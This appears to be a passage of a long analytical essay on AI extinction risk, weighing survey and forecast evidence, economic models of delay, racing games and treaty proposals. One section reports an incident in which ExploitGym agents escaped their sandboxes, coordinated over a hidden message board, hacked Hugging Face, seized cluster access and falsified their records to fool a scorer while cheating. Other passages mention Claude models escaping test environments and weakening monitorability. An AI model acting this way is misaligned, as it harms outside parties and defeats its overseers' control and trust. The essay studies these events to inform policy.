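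The 0.1 points is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody can observe such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened. If the policy's true effect were a thousandth as large, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125 million per life. If the policy made the danger worse, it would raise the expected number of deaths as well as costing money.

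## Estimating the risk and weighing it against the benefits

People rely on three kinds of evidence to estimate the chance of human extinction, because they can't estimate it by counting past cases. Tests and incidents show what models do and whether their developers notice, but they don't give a probability of disaster. Experts offer probabilities, but none has a record of getting such forecasts right. Company staff have seen models that outsiders haven't, but outsiders can't check their claims, and the staff who speak out may not be typical.

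### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software by running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no intended access to the internet or to other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service for downloading software. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

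The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the right answer illegitimately but expected the scorer to check how they got it, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

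Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway to help the group cheat. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but in every case the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a person.

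The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) says that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI's slowness to notice is at least as worrying as the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening. The company's monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

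The incident supports parts of the argument about losing control. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group, a small example of seeking power because it helps with other aims. But their aim was a test score, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, even though Sol agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

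### Two readings of the same event

Amodei considers it irrelevant that the damage was small, because a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a forecast specific enough to check by the autumn of 2027.

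Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that the incident was primarily a security failure and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. They also see it as evidence that warning signs come early, since the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

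Other critics object to the language used to describe the agents. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may overlook the decisions of OpenAI's managers. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objects to a popular summary that called the agents "secret AI civilizations". But Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that testing needs to improve greatly.

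These readings conflict less than they seem to. Better security would probably have stopped the attack, but one of the world's leading AI companies didn't have it. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on control methods improving as fast as the agents do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported for the UK AI Security Institute in December that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

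We can't estimate how often such behaviour occurs from incidents alone. METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder, but nobody has published the number of agent runs in which nothing went wrong. Companies also have wide discretion over what they reveal. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

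### What people inside the companies believe

In one week of September 2026, two researchers announced that they had resigned from Anthropic. Newsday's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The other, Joe Benton, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, where less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers put it more mildly in public.

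Others supported him. One Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies had already signed a milder letter, which argued that society may need the option to buy time (Reece, 2026).

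Someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue such a warning is probably sincere, although some critics dismiss these warnings as advertising. Sincere people can still be wrong. People who worry about AI are also more likely to join safety teams in the first place, and a colleague who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to resign or post about it. A dozen public warnings are therefore weak evidence of what thousands of other employees think.

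Companies' actions might be better evidence than their words, but those actions are mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of the work it had to do on safety. OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a quarter, which would be a good reason to wait anyway. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

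### Surveys of researchers

In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their signatures showed that some of the field's leaders worried about extinction too, not only outsiders. But the statement gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 50% could both sign it.

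Later that year, Grace, Stewart and colleagues did ask researchers for probabilities. Their survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited. They randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question about extinction.

| What AI might cause | Median | Mean |
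|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that mentioning a specific cause makes the danger seem more likely. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the survey's finding that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

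The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk on the subject at Harvard, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question, three times the researchers' mean.

Estimates by well-known individuals are harder still to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures of 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio, 10–25% for Amodei and more than 95% for Yudkowsky, but notes that many of these people give no date and don't mean the same thing by "doom". For example, it lists 46% for Christiano, which in a 2023 post was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die within those ten years at 20%.

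*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the most recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. We can't infer a probability from that answer, because a researcher might support a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction or because of job losses.

### The tournament that argument did not settle

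*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022 to find out whether discussion would bring people's estimates closer together. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, read one another's reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered money for accurate and persuasive work.

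| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

At the end, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters', partly because the two groups had different starting points. Many superforecasters began with how rarely species as widespread as ours go extinct, and wanted strong evidence before moving far from a tiny number. Many experts began with a mechanism that seemed plausible and asked what would stop it. Evidence that AI was becoming more capable didn't show which starting point was right.

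A second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would change their minds, but found none that would close much of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close, with the worried group giving about a 40% chance of a terrible outcome from AI and the sceptics about 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI would transform the world.

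There is now evidence on that question. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 81%. AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026.

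Sceptics who relied on slow progress should raise their estimates somewhat. But faster progress supports only one part of the argument about extinction. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

Waiting for more data won't settle the matter either. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate would imply a 99.95% chance of surviving the first ten years, and the experts' estimate a 99.6% chance, so surviving a decade would hardly favour either estimate. The estimates are evidence that informed people don't regard the risk as negligible, but they can't justify a policy that makes sense at 3% and not at 2%. It is more useful to check whether a decision would change at any level of risk between about 0.4% and 10% or more.

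### The cost of a year's delay

Slowing AI down would also lead to more deaths if AI could cure diseases. Suppose we count only the people alive today, and assume that advanced AI would prevent every one of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the probability of extinction by 60 million/8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points.

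The assumption is extremely generous to AI, because many people already die of conditions that doctors know how to treat, new drugs would still need trials, and the saved patients might gain only a few years. The table varies the assumption and assumes that extinction would cost the average person 40 years of life. The last three columns give the share of the total risk that a one-year delay would have to remove, using the two medians from the tournament and the 10% suggested by Anthropic's researcher.

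| Benefit that a one-year delay would postpone | Break-even cut in risk | If the risk is 0.38% | If it is 3% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing every death | 0.75 points | Impossible | 25% | 7.5% |
| Postponing every death by ten years | 0.19 points | 49% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Preventing a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points | 20% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| Postponing a tenth of deaths by ten years | 0.019 points | 5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

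Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and the most optimistic estimate of AI's medical benefits should oppose any delay, because even eliminating the risk would save too few lives to justify waiting. If the risk is 10% and the medical benefits are modest, a one-year delay is worthwhile even if it removes only 1/500 of that risk. So the case for delay depends as much on how large the benefits are as on how large the risk is.

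Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what developers do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If "greatly" means by a quarter or more, a one-year delay would pass or break even in every case in the table except the first two with a 0.38% risk. But if only careful developers observed the delay, the risk could stay the same or increase.

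### Jones's model of growth and existential risk

The calculation above leaves out prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it whenever they like, which ends both the growth and the risk.

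1. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today.
2. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. It also carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth *v* times consumption, an expected loss of 1% × *v*.
3. Continuing is worthwhile as long as 10% is greater than 1% × *v*, so people should stop when *v* reaches 10.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How fast it rises depends on γ, which is defined so that when consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 2 to the power γ.

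| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-half | After 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | One-quarter | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | One-eighth | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With the same growth and danger, the acceptable risk ranges from one in three to about one in 40, depending on γ. Economists commonly use values of γ from 1 to about 3, and nobody can say which is right for people many times richer than anyone today.

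When γ is 2, even infinite wealth has limited value. On Jones's scale, a year at today's living standard is worth 6 and a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7, so nobody should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to become infinitely rich tomorrow. The limit falls to 1 in 13 when γ is 3. When γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

Longer lives change the answer because their value doesn't diminish in the same way. A rich person gains little from a tenth car but still has good reason to want another decade of life. Suppose AI halves the annual chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, leaves living standards unchanged, and people discount the future by 1% a year. The value of a life is proportional to 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50, without AI and 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67, with it. People would then be better off accepting any one-time extinction risk below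 25%, whatever the value of γ. Jones likewise finds that lower mortality makes much larger risks acceptable.

So the case for taking a serious risk with AI rests mainly on its medical benefits. Wealth alone justifies only a small risk unless γ is close to 1, and the estimates of the medical benefits depend on trials that AI has not yet sped up.

The model also treats the danger as fixed. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk instead depends on how carefully people build AI. Jones (2025) addresses this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By similar reasoning, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer could be justified even without counting future generations. That conclusion holds only if the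 spending reduces the risk, which is as hard to establish as the size of the risk.

### Bostrom on when to wait

Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about the harm of delay from two ethical starting points. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who could ever live. On this view, an immense number of possible lives are lost every second that humanity postpones settling other star systems. But the universe will last for billions of years, so safety matters far more than speed. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

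Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who already exist, all of whom will die without superintelligence. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy might rise to 1,400 years. Building it would then increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

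The 97% limit comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, although people could instead wait until it is safer.

To find the best time to launch, assume again that superintelligence would end all deaths, that the risk today is 20%, and that 0.75% of people die each year. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the reduction in risk would save more lives than would be lost to the delay.

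| Risk that a year of safety work removes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | 20% |
| 10% of what remains | About 10 years | 7% |
| 50% of what remains | About 4 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom's own models, which allow for discounting and differences in quality of life, often favour building a powerful system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This resembles Amodei's reasoning that researchers learn most from the systems they have to make safe. But such a pause would come when commercial pressure is greatest, and Bostrom warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

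### Who agreed to the risk?

A patient can refuse surgery, but most of the 8 billion people who would share the risk from AI have never been asked whether they accept it. Adding up their expected years of life is no substitute for their consent. Coxon's phrase about gambling with our lives expresses the same objection. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

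Averages also hide a conflict between old people, for whom delay is more dangerous, and young people, who have more reason to wait for a safer launch. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%. If superintelligence would end all deaths, the 80-year-old should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 5 percentage points. For the 20-year-old, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough.

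Defenders of speed can reply that nobody consented to delay either, and that the deaths of people waiting for a cure matter just as much. But many ethical views hold that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one. A company that released a drug with a 3% chance of killing every patient could not defend itself by pointing to the lives it expected to save.

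Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, because any one person could then block any technology, even a safe one. Democracies usually rely instead on laws that a majority can change, and Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI. But people in India and Nigeria can't vote in American elections, and they would die in the same catastrophe.

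## Deciding whether the risk needs a coordinated global response

A government can regulate the AI companies on its own territory without asking any other government. It needs an international agreement only if a risk meets three tests:

1. The harm crosses borders, so people can suffer from what foreign developers do.
2. One actor's caution fails if the others race.
3. The parties can check whether everyone is complying. Otherwise the honest ones bear the cost while the cheats get ahead.

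| Danger | Does the harm cross borders? | Does one actor's caution fail? | Can others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Yes | Yes, if another developer's model gives the same help | Partly, by testing released models |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if a rival builds a similar system | Partly, since data centres are visible but research isn't |
| Worldwide seizure of power | Yes | Yes, and restraint may even help the person seizing it | Poorly |
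| Job losses | Mostly no | No, since each state can support its own workers | No need |

Job losses need good national policy more than a treaty. Loss of control meets the first test because an agent that reaches the internet can attack computers anywhere. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers in July, and that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems.

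The second test depends on how close the competitors are. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A company that stopped for a year would fall behind its American rivals, and if they all stopped, a Chinese company could take the lead. If one developer were ten years ahead, its own government could deal with most of the danger alone.

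### Why careful developers might race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows how developers who all want to avoid a disaster can still cause one. In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety.

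A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The constant *e* measures enmity. If it is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If it is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ.
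2. Overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. The follower therefore holds back only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't afford more safety than that.

The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
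| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The danger is greatest when the race is close and the teams hate to lose to each other. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can information about capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind can tell how small a cut in safety would put it ahead. An agreement under which rivals publish their capabilities but limit nothing could therefore make a race more dangerous.

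The model assumes that safety work always slows a team down. Amodei disputes this, arguing that good safety practices also attract staff. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to exert this influence, which makes its rivals race too. Basu cites The New York Times' finding that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems, which suggests that the pressure to neglect safety is real.

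### Safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. Protection from extinction fits this definition. Each country usually does too little to provide a public good, because it pays the whole cost of its efforts and receives only part of the benefit.

The $1 trillion policy in the earlier example saves lives at an expected cost of $125,000 each, counting everyone in the world. If the United States paid for all of it and counted only its own 340 million people, the cost would be about $2.9 million per life, still less than the $10 million or more at which American regulators usually value a life. On the same basis, a country of 10 million people would pay $100 million per life, so it would prefer to let other countries pay.

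The United States could therefore have good reason to act even if nobody helped, provided its action worked. Whether it would work depends on the kind of public good it was trying to provide. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes best-shot goods from weakest-link goods. With a best-shot good, the greatest single effort determines what everyone gets. Safety research is largely like this, because once one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect misbehaving agents, every developer can use it. With a weakest-link good, such as a sea wall around an island, the smallest effort determines what everyone gets. Restraint is closer to this, because one company that releases a dangerous model can undo the caution of all the others.

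Governments can pay for safety research without a treaty, but restraining AI development requires an agreement, though only among the few countries whose companies could build the most dangerous systems.

### A two-player game

A simple game shows what such an agreement has to achieve. Two states each choose to pace or to race. A state that races alone wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing, while if both make the same choice, each gets 5. The chance of disaster is 5% if neither races, 30% if one does and 40% if both do. A disaster reduces each state's result by *L*, so its expected result is its prize minus the chance of disaster times *L*.

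| Loss *L* | Both pace | Race alone | Pace while the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7 | −3 | 1 | Race |
| 30 | 3.5 | 1 | −9 | −7 | Do what the other does |
| 60 | 2 | −8 | −18 | −19 | Pace |

When *L* is 10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 4.5 if both paced. A promise to pace is worthless unless cheating has consequences. The simplest consequence is that the other state finds out in time to race too, which reduces the cheat's result from 7 to 1. If the chance of this is above 42%, cheating is worse on average than pacing, so inspections can be imperfect as long as they are quick.

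When *L* is 30, each state does best by matching the other's choice to race or pace. Each should pace if it believes there is at least a 44% chance that the other will. The agreement can work without punishments if both sides are open enough for each to see that the other is keeping its word.

When *L* is 60, each state should pace even if the other races, because a second racer would add to a danger that is already too high. States that share this estimate can pace without an agreement, but they need to convince any state that puts the loss at 10, because that state will race anyway and leave everyone with a 30% risk. Joint research on the danger may therefore do more good than inspections.

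Pacing is the better response to a pacing rival once *L* exceeds 20, and to a racing rival once *L* exceeds 50. Extinction would surely be more than five times as bad for a state as winning would be good. But these thresholds depend on the risks I invented. If each risk were a tenth as large, the thresholds would rise to 200 and 500, so a government that dreads disaster but thinks it very unlikely could reasonably race.

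Leaders of AI companies talk as though they are in the middle case. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. But expressing support requires no sacrifice, and people in the *L* = 10 case would also say they were willing to pace if others did.

The game also shows how an unequal agreement can fail. Suppose *L* is 30, but pacing preserves the leader's advantage, so that the leader gets 8 and the follower gets 2. The follower's result is then 0.5 from pacing and 1 from racing alone, so it will cheat if it can. It needs a share of more than 2.5 to keep to the agreement. A plan that asks China to slow down while denying it chips has the same problem.

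### Four proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pacing plan | How soon a new model can improve the next one, and models whose safety lags behind their capability | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies | Evaluators find a model in use during its waiting period |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Size of training runs, and some research | Treaty officials and national intelligence agencies | Undeclared chips, unexplained power use, whistleblowers |
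| Inspection agency | Whatever its members agree to license | International inspectors | Company records don't match the chips |
| National action alone | Domestic companies and chip exports | National regulators and courts | Audits at home, smuggled chips abroad |

**Amodei's pacing plan** has become stricter over the year. In June he called for mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He said the steps might happen in a different order.

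The November sequel turns this into five principles, set out by Parekh, for an American law. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and training. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Companies could go ahead with models that passed certain capability thresholds only if the models' safety and security had improved to match.

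Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, which Reuters attributes to pressure from investors and rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, while the waits Amodei recommends would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he says he wants.

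The real delay would be shorter, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. If each new model makes research twice as fast, the old one does half as much during the wait as the new one would have. Half the wait is therefore lost, for a total of six weeks under Anthropic's rule and six to nine months under the proposed law. If a new model made research ten times as fast, nine-tenths of the wait would be lost. The rule therefore restrains companies most when AI is speeding up research the most, which is sensible. It also limits how many generations can build on one another in a year, to 26 with a 14-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait.

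Häggström thinks development should stop altogether. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing to 85. The comparison fits the 14 days, but it fits the general idea of pacing less well. A slower driver in fog learns nothing new about the cliff, while safety researchers can use extra time to study the models they have.

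Anthropic has also taken costlier steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company. But a company can cancel a voluntary step when it becomes too expensive.

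Karpf raises the problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so the law would burden its rivals more. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill and earns a fifth of what its engineers do will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks such evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

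The November plan answers part of this objection. Government testers with the power to block a training run would not depend on a company's goodwill. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to write its own rules would be unlikely to ask for either. The plan still needs a way to pay evaluators without making them dependent on the companies, such as a levy that a public agency collects and distributes.

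**A treaty against building superintelligence** would go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about 1/500 of the estimated total for Grok 4. The coalition would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. People could keep using existing AI.

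These two limits fit together well, because a secret cluster of 16 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, would take five years to reach 10²⁴. But algorithmic progress would make the 10²⁴ limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with 10²⁴ operations after 5.7 years, or after 2.7 years if it falls tenfold a year. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, but officials would find it much harder to detect a few people with a new idea than a large data centre. The ban on large runs would itself slow algorithmic progress, since some of it depends on large experiments.

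A long halt could also sacrifice large benefits. If advanced AI would end all deaths, a 20-year halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by 15 percentage points to break even, based on the earlier figure of 0.75 points a year. That is more than the total risk that most researchers see. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, 1.5 points would be enough. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest for people who think the risk is high, the medical benefits are modest or future generations are important.

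**An inspection agency** could enforce either kind of limit. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, a coalition of democracies can't manage them. It calls for a United Nations process on verification, and for a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The countries most exposed to biological attacks and cyberattacks would have a central role in setting the standards. This would give people in India and Nigeria some say over a danger they share.

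The main objection is that such a body would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could block competitors, favour one state's companies or, in the worst case, help someone gain a permanent monopoly on advanced AI. The Toda Peace Institute proposes that it work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. An agency that only counted chips and published its findings would have far less power to abuse than one that licensed models, and it could begin work before states agreed on what to ban.

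**National action alone** is the quickest option, and supporters of a treaty sometimes understate its value. American companies lead, so an American law would cover most frontier systems. But if the lead over China is only six to twelve months, the United States can delay development for extra caution by no more than that without losing it.

Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules, and that they should protect their advantage in chips. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly for this reason. Alongside his safety law, he supports three bills in Congress that would tighten control over chips. Mowshowitz lists the bills as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues, however, that treating AI as a race with one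 winner makes conflict between the United States and China more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

Both arguments have force. Fear of an authoritarian victory is a good reason not to slow AI development alone for long, but it does little to justify refusing an agreement that both sides can verify. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles even though each considered the other a mortal enemy. Export controls can help with such an agreement if the United States is prepared to relax them in return for inspections. If it keeps them whatever China does, China has less to gain from slowing down.

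### What chips, data centres and inspectors can verify now

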